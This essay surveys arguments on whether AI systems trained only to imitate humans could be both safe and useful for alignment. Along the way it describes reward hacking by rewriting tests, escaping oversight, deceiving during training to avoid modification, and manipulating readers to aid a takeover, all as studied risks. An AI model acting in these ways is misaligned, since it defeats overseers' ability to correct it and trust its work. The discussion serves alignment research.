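# Whether AI systems limited to imitating humans could do enough to matter

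## What is a human imitator, and why might it be safe?

A human imitator is an artificial intelligence (AI) system trained to act as a particular person, or group of people, would act in the same situation. Researchers call the training method imitation learning and the person or group being copied the demonstrator. The idea interests people who fear that advanced AI could escape human control, because a faithful copy of ordinary people would presumably be no more likely to try to wipe out humanity than they are. The drawback is that such a system may also be limited to human abilities, and other developers don't have to accept that limit.

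### Predicting the next action

Suppose a researcher is debugging a program that gives wrong answers, and her computer records everything she sees and does. So far, she has run a test, seen it fail, and opened the file that loads the data. An imitation learner uses this record to assign probabilities to her next action. It might give 60% to printing the first rows of data, 30% to looking up who last changed the file, and 10% to asking a colleague. Training compares such probabilities with what she did next at a very large number of recorded moments, each time adjusting the system's internal numbers to make the real action more probable. In use, the system picks an action at random according to its probabilities. The computer carries out the action and adds the result to the record, and the system predicts again.

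Reinforcement learning trains a system using scores. Developers might award a point whenever the test passes, let the system try many sequences of actions, and strengthen whichever ones earned points. A sequence that earns points might properly repair the code, or it might rewrite the test so that it always passes. The imitator's training takes no account of whether the test passes, so it will rewrite the test about as often as the person it imitates would, and it will also reproduce her typos and wrong turns.

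With a weak system, the difference is a nuisance. But according to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), a sufficiently capable reward-trained system would likely recognise an incentive to escape human oversight and interfere with whatever process sets its reward.

The same paper describes the leading language models as hybrids. Developers first train a base model only to predict text, much of it written by people, and then train it further on reward, with a penalty for straying too far from the base model's predictions. So the systems behind products such as ChatGPT are not human imitators in the sense used here, though they grew out of something close to one, and the penalty does not by itself preserve whatever safety the base model had. Even a base model is an imperfect example of a human imitator, because predicting the writing of millions of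 people differs from predicting what one competent researcher does at work.

### The argument from bad imitation

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025, *AI Magazine*) makes the fullest case for the safety of pure imitators. It argues that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let everyone die if they did. A system that did both would be a terrible imitation of anybody and easy to tell apart from a real person. But training pushes an imitation learner towards being hard to tell apart from a real person. Anyone who expects such a system to cause extinction therefore needs to explain carefully how training could miss its target so badly.

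Nobody has taken over the world, but nobody has been able to, so we can't infer from history what a person would do if they could. Plenty of people have wanted much more power than they had. The argument that people wouldn't cause human extinction is stronger, since very few people, however powerful, want everyone dead, including their own families. An imitator of roughly human ability also seems unable to take over the world, like the person it imitates. Some of its safety then comes from its weakness, so a developer who makes it more capable by means other than imitation can't assume it will stay safe.

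The claim is also narrow. It concerns extinction, and an accurate imitation of a fraudster will commit fraud.

### Krueger's objection

Most of the counter-arguments Cohen and Hutter consider involve a component inside the imitator that pursues its own goals. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), the AI researcher David Krueger raises a version that requires no hidden motive, only a small error in what the imitator learns. Krueger argues that human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible learner that prefers simple explanations should end up approximating a planning process, though probably not exactly. A person plans over a limited period and wants only so much of anything, and the learner might infer a version of her planning without those limits. It would then be a stronger planner than the person it copies, with goals that don't quite match hers, and gaining power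 would help it achieve almost any goal.

Krueger was far from certain about this. He noted that small mistakes in imitation might be fairly harmless and that designers could choose a family of models in which planning is unlikely to arise.

Cohen and Hutter restate the worry as the claim that "do X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "do X as a human would", and they give two replies. First, the learner has to explain all of its data. Even if every recorded action in a few special contexts happened to be the best possible one, a model in which people become perfect optimisers only in those contexts would be a complicated account of the whole record, and a preference for simplicity counts against it. Second, they deny that human behaviour ever looks optimal in the dangerous sense. People agonise for hours over the wording of a paper and build ever smaller computer chips, but they don't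 first seize the world's resources to be on the safe side. If a slightly different model would fit the records better, training should move the learner to that model.

This answer seems sound to me for planners that differ from people in everyday conduct, because ordinary data will expose them. It is less convincing as an account of how real networks learn. In the discussion under his post, Krueger doubted that anyone building imitators in the coming decades would get copies indistinguishable from the original. He has also suggested that a neural network might grasp planning in general before it learns the particular ways humans plan badly, which would leave a dangerous period in between.

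A related argument is that a planner inside the network might imitate well during training only to avoid being changed, then pursue its own goals once the network is in use. Cohen and Hutter reply that the planner's only useful job during training would be to approve the output of whichever part does the imitating. "A rock could do that," they write, so training should replace the planner with something simpler or gradually remove it. They don't claim this argument is conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture.

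Some situations will still be unlike anything in the record, and in those the data can't distinguish a human way of acting from a simpler, inhuman one. Cohen's own 2024 paper with Bengio stresses this problem. In a new situation, an open-minded learner doesn't yet know enough to rule out actions the demonstrator would never take, so it has to give them some probability, and it should be especially slow to rule out simple ones. A system that merely samples from its forecasts will seldom take such actions, but even rare ones are a concern if they are irreversible.

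### Acting only where the models agree

One remedy is to let the imitator hand the decision back to the human. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents an algorithm that does this, with a proof that covers settings that never restart. In any setting, a learner's own actions can lead it into situations the demonstrator never met, where it makes more errors, and those errors lead it into even less familiar situations. Earlier proofs handled this problem by assuming the learner could repeatedly start afresh, which is possible in a driving simulator but not for a sales representative who has offended a client.

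The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Begin with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, and give each model $\pi$ a starting weight $w(\pi)$, with all the weights summing to 1. The list could contain every computer program that runs within a certain time limit, with more weight on shorter programs.
2. Each time the demonstrator acts, multiply every model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action. Then rescale the weights to sum to 1.
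3. Rank the models by weight. Keep a model if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. The designers choose $\alpha$, a small positive number, and a smaller $\alpha$ keeps more models.
4. For each possible action, find the lowest probability that any kept model gives it, and take the action with that probability. Where the models disagree these lowest values sum to less than 1. With the leftover probability, $\theta$, ask the demonstrator to choose.

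Here is step 4 for the researcher with the failing test, with invented numbers and three kept models.

| Next action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print the data | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Look up who changed the file | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ask a colleague | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete the data | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The lowest values sum to 0.7, so the imitator asks the researcher the remaining 30% of the time. It never deletes the data on its own, even though Model C assigns that a 10% probability.

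Now suppose that one of the kept models is exactly right about her. The imitator's own chance of taking any given action is then no higher than hers. Asking adds a little, because she may pick that action when asked, so the total chance is at most $(1+\theta)$ times what it would have been with her at the keyboard. Over a long run these factors multiply. Everything therefore depends on how quickly $\theta$ shrinks, and the paper's first theorem bounds it:

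$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{3}\right]\;\le\; |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w(\pi^d)}+12\right)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$, $|A|$ is the number of possible actions, $\pi^d$ is the true model of the demonstrator, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible runs. Since the sum of cubes is finite, the probability of asking must fall towards zero, but the imitator may continue asking forever. For example, if $\theta_t$ fell as $1/\sqrt{t}$, the sum of cubes would be finite, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps and would never stop asking.

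A second theorem addresses the assumption that one of the kept models is exactly right. The true model stays in the kept set at every step with probability at least $1-\alpha/w(\pi^d)$, so the designers need to set $\alpha$ well below the true model's starting weight, $w(\pi^d)$.

The main result concerns bad events. Let $B$ be any event within the first $t$ steps, let $p$ be its probability if the demonstrator had acted throughout, and write $s$ for the right-hand side of the bound on asking. The probability that $B$ happens under the imitator, while the true model stays in the kept set, is at most

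$$\frac{t^{2}s}{\left(\log\dfrac{t^{2}s}{27p}-3\log\log\left(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^{3}}$$

This bound goes to zero as $p$ does. If an event would be sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator acting, it stays unlikely with the imitator acting, however terrible the event is. This is the first such guarantee for a world without restarts.

However, $p$ must be extremely small for the bound on bad events to fall below 1, which it must do to be informative. If the true model has a starting weight of one in a million and $\alpha$ is one in a hundred million, the true model survives with 99% probability. But $s$ is then above $10^{31}$, and the bound falls below 1 only when $p$ starts with more than ten billion zeros after the decimal point. For realistic numbers, the theorem shows how the bound changes with $p$ but doesn't give a usable figure.

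The algorithm can perform far better than its bounds guarantee. Cohen and colleagues tested it on a toy problem in which a travel agent picks restaurant features for three clients, each of whom quits if the choices stop matching their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million candidate models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the agent for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. More than half of the steps had no request to answer. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's bound for this case is above $10^{50}$.

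### What the proof needs

The proof assumes that the list of models includes an exact model of the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often infeasible, since any computer model of a person will contain some error, and they hope that a close approximation would be enough. Following their advice on $\alpha$ requires estimating the true model's starting weight, and they give no general guidance on how to do that. The result on bad events also assumes that the world and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way no matter who chose it. Finally, a demonstrator has to be available whenever the system queries them.

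That last requirement could mean asking a very large number of questions. When Cohen (2021) presented the theorem in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* to other alignment researchers, Paul Christiano replied with a hard case in which there are $N$ models, only one of them right, and $N$ risky decisions, with a different wrong model disagreeing with the rest at each one. The imitator would have to ask every time. The number of questions would then grow in proportion to $1/w(\pi^d)$, which could be absurdly large for a model as complex as a person. Cohen thought the case far-fetched. He argued that in practice many wrong models would fail together early on, and the true model's weight would climb quickly. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a variant for demonstrators who never act at random, in which the number of questions depends mainly on the ratio of the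 treacherous models' weight to the true model's. Christiano accepted the sketch but thought there was a significant chance that the ratio was astronomically large, and nobody in the exchange could calculate it.

No one can run the ideal algorithm in practice, either. It is computable in principle if the programs have a time limit, but it would have to keep weights for an endless list of them. Cohen and colleagues call it intractable in the 2024 paper and leave a practical approximation as an open question. Several neural networks trained side by side could replace the kept models, and the imitator would ask the human when the networks disagreed. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe could happen, because the networks might all leave out the same possibility.

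Some later work drops the list of programs. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) assume instead that if the mentor's action was safe in one case, it is probably safe in a case that closely resembles it. They prove that even with this assumption, in the worst case, any learner either keeps asking for help at a steady rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a class simple enough to learn by standard methods, their algorithm ends up almost as safe as the mentor, while the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero. No one knows whether a working scientist's judgement belongs to such a class.

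### The price of the safer design

This kind of caution has drawbacks. A human imitator needs detailed records of people at work, may have to stop and wait for an answer, and aims to do what a person would do even when a better option is available. The safety tax, or alignment tax, is the capability, time or money that a developer gives up by choosing a safer design over the strongest one available. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divides it into worse performance, extra development effort and delay before release. He suggests measuring the loss of performance by the extra computation needed to make up for it. If the safer system must attempt every task twice and keep the better attempt to match the stronger one, the tax is 100%.

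A design is competitive if it can do the tasks that matter about as cheaply and as soon as less safe systems can. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguishes three ways a system can fall short: it can perform worse than its rivals, cost more to build or run, or arrive later. How much each shortfall matters depends on how AI develops. If the first AI to pass some threshold improves itself so fast that its owners gain a decisive lead, a project that finishes 100 days later loses, even if its system is twice as capable at half the price. If AI instead fills the economy over decades, a 100-day delay hardly matters, and price and quality determine which designs spread.

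Weak results may be the most acceptable shortcoming in alignment research, because safety findings don't have to compete in a market. In Leike's example, the research needed to align a new AI system costs 1% as much as developing the system. A 1,000% tax on that research would raise its cost to only 11% of the development cost, and he thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold performance penalty could be acceptable. He doesn't make the same allowance for delay. If alignment research falls behind the growth of AI capabilities, the alternative is to slow or pause AI development, which he calls a very difficult coordination problem.

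## What would a human-level system have to accomplish to matter?

A slow or limited system can still be worth building if the job it has to do is small enough. People who fear an AI catastrophe disagree about how big the job is. Some think that whoever first builds very powerful AI must use it to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. Others would settle for AI that speeds up safety research and secures software, hoping that many such contributions add up.

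### The pivotal weak act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets the highest standard. In 2022 he argued that a safe AI system achieves nothing just by being safe. His example was a sponge, which is safe but doesn't stop another company from building a lethal AI six months later. He expected five more developers to gain the ability to destroy the world within two years of the first. He concluded that somebody has to use AI for a "pivotal act", a feat large enough to prevent everyone else from building AI that kills everyone. His usual illustration is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but offers it as a slight overestimate of the power a pivotal act would take.

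By this standard, a system that is safe because it is weak matters only if it can perform a pivotal act. Yudkowsky thinks no "pivotal weak act" exists, because it would have to meet three conditions at once:

1. The AI is so weak that it would be harmless even if its goals were wrong.
2. The act stops any other AI from destroying the world a year later.
3. People can't do it without AI. (If they could, they should do it now.)

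He reasons that rival developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people who want to stop them. If people can't stop them today, an AI that can must work out things people couldn't, so it is no longer weak enough to be harmless. People also can't make it safe by checking its plan first, because the plan depends on facts about the world that they don't know.

A human imitator doesn't have to be weak to be harmless. Cohen and Hutter's case for imitation rests largely on what training selects for, so a thousand good imitations of decent engineers could be far more capable than one engineer and still not want to hurt anybody. This defence gets weaker as the task gets closer to Yudkowsky's example of destroying every GPU on Earth. No one has records of people doing that, and an imitator is least reliable in situations its training data doesn't cover. A group able to overrule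 every government and company would also be dangerous even if its members were ordinary humans.

The requirement that people can't do it without AI leaves more room for human-level systems, because a task can be out of reach either when nobody could think of the solution or when too few qualified people have too little time. Yudkowsky's inference that the AI must outthink us holds only when nobody could think of the solution. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) objects that society has put very little total effort into alignment, so MIRI's failure to solve it tells us little about its difficulty. If a set of experiments would take a thousand researcher-years, the existing researchers might not finish before a rival deploys something dangerous. Imitators might finish in time, and a person could follow every step. But rivals can use the same kind of labour to speed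 up their own AI, so it helps only if a larger share of it goes to protective tasks than otherwise would have.

*“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* returns to Yudkowsky's original definition, which is stricter than casual use of the term suggests. It covers only actions that make a large positive difference a billion years later. Delaying AI for a few years isn't enough by itself. One commenter there explains that a six-year delay would qualify if someone also had a plan certain to succeed provided humanity lasted six years. Adding to a large pool of useful work isn't enough either. A machine that settled mathematical questions would help alignment research by advancing mathematics, but many other things also help alignment research.

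Yet one use of human-level minds is pivotal under the same definition. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI builds machines that scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. Each would do about 27 years of thinking in a day. They would be no cleverer than people, but they could spend decades or centuries on alignment without hurrying. So he accepts that human-level thought could change the outcome. The difficulty is getting so much of it so soon, which in his example takes an AI capable of advanced nanotechnology.

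If imitation learning could produce good enough copies of researchers, nobody would need the scanning machines. Yudkowsky doubts that it can, because most human thinking is hidden and never recorded in a dataset. Christiano calls this fairly plausible but not obvious. In 2022, citing the previous five years of progress in language models, he gave roughly 50-50 odds that imitating human thought would be economically competitive when AI starts to transform the world. The leading models now combine imitation with reward, so their success since then doesn't show whether imitation alone would be competitive.

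### Spreading the act across many institutions

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky that anything strong enough to stop all other AI is too strong for weakness to make it safe. But in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022), he denies that a single actor has to stop all other AI. Many states and companies could each make part of the change, in what he calls a pivotal process.

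His example is an "immune system" against rogue AI. The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of devices stands ready to use an electromagnetic pulse to disable hardware that seems to be running a rogue AI. If one institution imposed this, it would be a pivotal act. If some companies designed the devices, others built them and various governments installed them on their own territory, it would be a pivotal process with the same outcome.

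Critch thinks the shared route is safer, partly because a plan to act alone would create fear and distrust. A laboratory that intends to burn the world's GPUs frightens other laboratories, which then rush to get there first. Such a laboratory also has to hire people willing to violate property law and national borders, and its chief executive would have reason to wonder whether they might turn on the company. A shared process can proceed piece by piece without raising these fears.

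Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounds less frightening than burning GPUs only because it is vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another commenter pointed out that software able to recognise a rogue AI would have to be complicated and often updated, which would probably make it hackable. A detector that raised a false alarm about a computer in China or Russia could start a war.

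These objections weaken the example more than the idea of sharing the work, and Critch had already asked readers to assume for the sake of argument that the immune system would be sufficient. Sharing the work does lower the standard that any one system has to meet. For example, people already know how to rewrite a hospital's insecure software, and a human-level system might do a lot of that work. Getting agreement is harder, because extra engineers could design better detectors but can't make a government install them. Critch concedes that the coordination problems are very difficult and doesn't predict that humanity will solve them.

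### Contributions that add up

Christiano goes further and calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He thinks aligned AI can shorten the dangerous period without any single decisive contribution, by advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and using up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise grow on. Free energy presumably includes things like unpatched software and easy ways to make money. If other systems have already fixed the software and taken the profits, a rogue AI has less to seize.

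Christiano expects AI to become useful for proposing ideas, spotting problems with them and suggesting changes well before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can double that pace, he thinks, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. If he is right, there will be a period when human-level help is available and worth having. He reads Yudkowsky as expecting AI to improve itself at enormous speed before it makes superhuman contributions to anything else.

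That period could be short. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that there probably isn't a strong technical barrier near human level, and that AI could go from doing a tiny fraction of intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years. He also grants that faster research on both sides doesn't remove the problem, since AI researchers could fail at alignment as humans have. He is writing about aligned AI in general, but a pure imitator would have to be available during those few years, when developers could choose reward-trained systems instead.

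People would also have to be able to tell good research from bad. Yudkowsky thinks they couldn't verify the outputs that mattered most. Christiano replies that in almost every field of research and development, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. That is true of a proof or a program that has to pass a test, but less obviously true of arguments about how a future, smarter system will behave, where experts disagree about what a good answer would look like. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* suggests starting with research that people can check by experiment or formal methods, then using the results to help automate the conceptual work. An imitator of human researchers should produce work that is relatively easy to check, because it should resemble work that other researchers already know how to review.

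Small contributions might still fail to add up. In the discussion under *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, one participant compares AI safety to a nuclear power station, which engineers make safe with many layers of protection that each stop some failures from spreading, rather than with one heroic intervention. Another answers that the world won't move smoothly into a good future unless somebody deliberately takes major steps to bring one about. According to the post itself, which falls between these two views, people needn't think in terms of pivotal acts, but many vague plans that sound helpful wouldn't end the period of acute danger even if they all succeeded.

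This seems like the right test for human-level systems. Doubling the output of alignment papers would be a real contribution, but it could leave the danger almost unchanged if nobody used the results or the papers didn't cover the hard parts of alignment. Supporters of gradual contributions still have to explain how the dangerous period ends, even if they don't have to name one decisive act.

### Enough to align the next generation

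One answer is that human-level systems only have to help with the next step. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued this in 2023 about large language models that predict text, and proposed asking the models for the work of human researchers. They accept that this limits the method to work that some conceivable person or group could do, because asking for more makes the model more likely to predict the output of an AI.

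The ceiling for AI systems that imitate humans is well above the ability of an average researcher. Hubinger and colleagues put it at whatever a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions over a reasonable period, such as five years, which they call the max-human level. They hope the first language models able to transform the world will have abilities below this level. If so, imitation would not have to produce a superintelligence to matter. Users could get almost everything those models can do by having them predict humans, and apply those abilities to aligning the next models, which will exceed the max-human level.

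Several things have to be true for this to work.

1. A superb team with five years and no distractions could solve the alignment problem for the next generation, or at least solve enough of it.
2. The predictor can reproduce what that team would find, including discoveries that depend on what the team learned along the way.
3. It does so before anybody deploys a dangerous system above the max-human level.
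4. The people building the next generation can recognise sound results and are willing to pay the cost of using them.
5. Once aligned, the next generation can handle whatever comes after it, or can help people stop the race.

Nobody knows whether the first of these is true. Christiano thinks we mostly don't know how hard alignment is, and five years is only an example. If solving it takes fifty years of work in which each discovery depends on the last, a max-human system, as Hubinger and colleagues define it, would not be enough.

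Hubinger and colleagues are more worried about timing. Once one laboratory shows that a predictive model is powerful, others will probably build similar models, and trying a reckless request costs far less than training a model. They expect powerful predictors to bring dangerous AI closer, since capabilities researchers can ask the models for capabilities research. By the time a model could predict a full solution to alignment, very little time might remain to use it. Even if only one careful laboratory had such a model, it would have to control what its staff asked. An employee who asks what share prices will be when he retires could receive an answer written, in effect, by a hostile superintelligence.

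They think some work can begin before there is a full solution. A weaker model might imitate one researcher who has slept well and is in a good mood. Since people are far more productive on their best days than on their worst, a long run of good days could help a lot with designing experiments, criticising arguments and writing code. This brings the threshold argument close to Christiano's view. Early systems make modest contributions, and the threshold matters when somebody has to align a system that no longer resembles a person.

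### Wentworth's limited number of bits

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that copying humans helps mainly when humanity is already close to success. He measures the distance in bits. If humanity's chance of surviving on its present course is $p$, the number of bits it needs is

$$\log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

One bit is enough to pick one of two equally likely possibilities. If humanity has a 1-in-32 chance of survival, it needs 5 bits, because halving 32 five times gives 1. If the chance is one in a million, it needs about 20. Wentworth claims that human mimicry can safely supply only a small number of bits, perhaps enough for the 1-in-32 case but probably not for the one-in-a-million case.

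Simulating researchers is different from predicting what they will write. In an ideal simulation, software copies of the researchers work for decades in a stable setting where no AI is going to take over. But people usually mean asking a language model for, say, a post that Wentworth will publish in 2050. To be useful, the model has to go well beyond the writing it learned from and produce new ideas. If it is very good at forecasting and AI is on course to take over before 2050, it will predict the takeover too. The most likely author of a 2050 post is then a superhuman AI pretending to be Wentworth. An accurate prediction of that post would include whatever the AI would write to manipulate the reader and help bring about its own takeover.

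Prompting the model for a post from a safer world doesn't solve this, because the model predicts what would follow the prompt in texts from our world. It may therefore produce what someone here imagines a safer world's researchers would write. Wentworth thinks engineers would have to change the model's internal picture of the world to get what those researchers would actually write, and he didn't consider the existing techniques nearly reliable enough.

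Hubinger and colleagues give a version of the problem that shows why the number of bits matters. Suppose the model assigns a probability $q$ to a hostile superhuman AI already existing and being able to fake any evidence the prompt mentions. Suppose also that, without such an AI, the events in the prompt have probability $p$. If the hostile AI is certain to fake them, the chance that it is behind the text is

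$$\frac{q}{q+(1-q)\,p}$$

For illustration, let $q$ be one in a thousand. If the prompt describes a success with a 1-in-32 chance, the hostile AI is behind about 3% of the answers. If the success has a one-in-a-million chance, it is behind 99.9% of them. These chances are the model's own estimates, so a user's optimism about alignment gives no protection if the model assigns alignment a low probability.

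Splitting the work into many modest requests helps only up to a point. If each answer independently has a 3% chance of coming from a hostile AI, a user should expect to get one from such an AI after about 33 requests. The risk doesn't build up this way if the model already has enough information to determine whether such an AI exists, because then either all the answers are affected or none are.

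Wentworth sees a further difficulty in the one-in-a-million case. Most futures in which humanity survives against such odds are strange, involving nuclear war, an asteroid or something nobody has thought of, and hardly any contain researchers working quietly for decades. Hubinger and colleagues are less discouraged, because the predicted researchers only have to find the answer, not save their own world with it. If war had destroyed the chip factories, for example, a few surviving researchers might work on alignment for many years, and people in the real world could use what they found.

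A commenter on Wentworth's argument objected that an unlikely world isn't necessarily hard to predict. Any exact sequence of rainy and sunny days is very improbable, yet each day in it is ordinary. A prompt could describe weather that happened to keep certain voters at home, which led to the election of politicians who regulate AI strictly. The commenter conceded that a clever model might treat such weather as evidence that an AI had arranged it. A prompt is therefore dangerous when a hostile AI would explain what it asks for better than chance does, and improbability alone isn't enough.

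Hardly any of this applies at first to a human imitator that predicts only what a researcher will do next at her desk today, because nothing about her situation is improbable. But if the imitator runs fast for a month and its record fills up with ten years of work, the calendar will no longer match the notes, and a good predictor will try to infer why. Another reply to Wentworth suggests restarting the imitated researcher each morning at the same date, with written notes of everything so far and no memory of writing them. This avoids forecasting the distant future, and the real researcher could occasionally check that the predictions were still on track. Hubinger and colleagues would still object to the notes, because a year of research that appears overnight is evidence of a powerful AI. Even if the model correctly concludes that a system like itself wrote them, it may not assume that the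 system was benign.

Wentworth still called the method the best of the naive alignment proposals. He wrote that if human-level AI arrived the next month, with no realistic way to delay its release, people should certainly ask it for alignment research, starting with the near future and reading each answer before asking for more. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (Lucassen and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar conclusion by comparing risks. It judged the danger of a manipulative prediction to be very low at the time and recommended accepting slightly more of that danger to reduce the chance of a likelier failure, such as running out of time. This tradeoff gets worse as AI improves, because a model with up-to-date knowledge should assign a higher probability to a hostile AI already existing.

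| Standard | What it demands | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Pivotal act | One feat that stops everyone else's AI from destroying the world | Yudkowsky, who thinks no system that is safe through weakness can do it |
| Pivotal process | Changes by many institutions that together have the same effect | Critch |
| Gradual contributions | Faster alignment research, convincing evidence of danger and fewer openings for a rogue AI | Christiano |
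| Max-human threshold | Enough work of the kind a superb human team could do to align the next generation in time | Hubinger and colleagues |
| Limited bits | A gap small enough to close without asking for very improbable successes | Wentworth |

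## What capability is given up by training only on imitation?

An AI that imitates humans can meet any of these standards only if somebody can build it before something more dangerous arrives, and if it isn't too much less capable than a system trained another way with the same computing power. Researchers argued about both conditions before today's language models existed, and experiments with games, mathematics and human judgement now give some idea of how much capability is lost.

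### Does an imitator have to model too much?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued in a 2019 exchange with Michael Cohen that a dangerous agent would probably come before a human imitator. An agent with a goal can decide how closely to model people, so an agent designing a better battery can mostly ignore human psychology and focus on chemistry. An imitator of a battery engineer has to predict the engineer, including distracting memories and habitual mistakes. Dai saw no way to leave these out, because nobody knows which parts of a mind an imitator can safely get wrong.

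Dai also argued that an accurate imitator of a person would be harder to train than an efficient learner. Developers use crude training methods that need huge amounts of data. If those methods produce an efficient learner, it can then learn what it needs about people by itself, from fairly little evidence. Using them to produce an accurate copy of a person directly would take far more records of people, and fewer possible results would be accurate enough. Dai was less sure that a finished imitator would need more resources to run.

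Cohen thought this unfairly compared a general learner with a finished imitator. If crude training can produce an efficient learner that pursues goals, it can also produce one that predicts, because predicting is no more complicated than pursuing goals. He also thought an agent that pursues goals has more to model than an imitator does. An imitator only has to predict what its demonstrator does in situations she meets. If her job is to watch security footage, it never has to work out what she would do as the head of a spy agency. An agent choosing between plans has to work out what would happen under each one, including the plans it rejects.

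Cohen conceded that an agent needs far less data than an imitator to learn chess, which requires no knowledge of people, and that the same is true to a lesser degree of driving. But he argued that an agent trying to take over the world would have to foresee how people would respond to its moves and how to get around their suspicions, so, like an imitator, it would need a good model of the cleverest part of human thinking. He suspected that the real disagreement was over whether this is true.

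Dai granted this for the sake of argument, though he still thought an AI might find a way to kill everyone without understanding human strategy very well. He then argued that a safe imitator has to get human values right, whereas a dangerous agent only needs to know that people will oppose it. Cohen replied that a moderate error in values would do little harm, because complete indifference to human life would be a very large error, and people pursue even their odd goals lazily and with some common sense. He expected a limited imitator to get people's quirks and biases wrong first, since the task determines most of what a person does at work.

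Cohen's answer works better against an agent that wins by outwitting people than against one that does its damage mainly through engineering or biology, where a rough model of people might be enough. However, the first broadly capable AI systems came from predicting human writing, not from goal-directed agents that learned about people along the way. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) observed that developers of the strongest language models spent the vast majority of their computing power on prediction, and guessed that the later training mostly directed abilities the models already had.

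That helps the case for imitators less than it might seem, because predicting text in general is easier than copying one person closely, and the safety argument depends on a close copy. A developer who has a good predictor has also done most of the work of building a reward-trained system, so any lead the imitator has may be short.

### Wording and working habits

Even a good predictor uses some of its capacity on things nobody wants. Training penalises the model by $\log(1/p)$ for each word, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the word the person actually wrote. The penalty doesn't depend on what the word was for, so failing to expect "therefore" instead of "so" can be penalised as much as failing to expect the step that solves the problem. Hubinger and colleagues accept that a predictor may use capacity on synonyms, grammar and formatting that a system trained on results could ignore.

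A model trained only to imitate people has to learn details such as format and tone as well as content, but the capability lost this way is probably not large. These details are easier to predict than the content, so once the model has learned them, further improvement has to come from predicting the content better. Users can also specify the format and tone in the prompt, which leaves the model with less to predict.

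They worry more about how a model organises its own reasoning. Language models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, and to do that well they have to divide the problem into parts that are easy for them. A model imitating a person would instead choose parts that are easy for people. For example, a researcher might avoid a plan that involved reading 400 papers and start with a careful diagram instead. A model that faithfully imitated the researcher would also start with the diagram, even though it could read the papers in minutes and might get the diagram wrong.

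Hubinger and colleagues call this a serious problem and suggest two partial remedies. Users could ask the model to predict a person whose strengths and weaknesses resemble its own, but that makes the model assign a higher probability to the "person" being an AI. Or they could ask it to predict a person whose job is to divide up work for an AI. The model would then infer that capable AI systems exist and might have written some of the text it predicts. Both remedies therefore bring back the danger of imitating an AI instead of a human.

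A predictor also has to allocate its internal attention, and a goal-directed agent might be better at that. This concern seems smaller, because any competent predictor already has to ignore most of the world to predict one part of it. But allocating attention well probably requires some planning, so the gain in ability comes with a version of the risk that Krueger described.

Faithful imitation also has a commercial drawback, because the imitator will answer yes if a customer asks whether it is human. Hubinger and colleagues suggest having a second model rewrite the answers to make clear that they come from an AI. A person could do that rewriting, so an imitator could too.

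### The better predictor loses at Go

The board game Go provided an early measurement of the capability lost by training only on imitation. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes two neural networks with the same architecture. One learned to predict the moves in a database of expert human games. The other, used in AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned only from games the program played against itself, 4.9 million of them in about three days. Before each move, the program explored 1,600 possible continuations, and training adjusted the network to better predict the moves this search selected and the winner of the game.

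The network that learned from people started stronger and remained better at predicting human players' moves. But the self-taught player, AlphaGo Zero, beat it within the first 24 hours of training. Both players searched ahead, so the difference came from what the networks had learned. AlphaGo Zero later came to prefer corner sequences that human players hadn't known.

A later match suggests that human games gave no lasting advantage even as a starting point. AlphaGo Master used almost the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but also drew on human data, and had beaten the strongest professionals 60–0 online. After 40 days of training, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat it 89 games to 11. DeepMind (2017), which built both programs, wrote that AlphaGo Zero was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

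Go is close to the worst case for an imitator because the rules are exact, a computer can play millions of games without consequences, and every game has an undisputed winner. Alignment research can't be repeated and scored in this way. Still, the Go result shows that predicting experts more accurately doesn't always mean being better at their task, and that training only on imitation can give up a great deal of capability where success is easy to score.

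### Copies that beat their demonstrators

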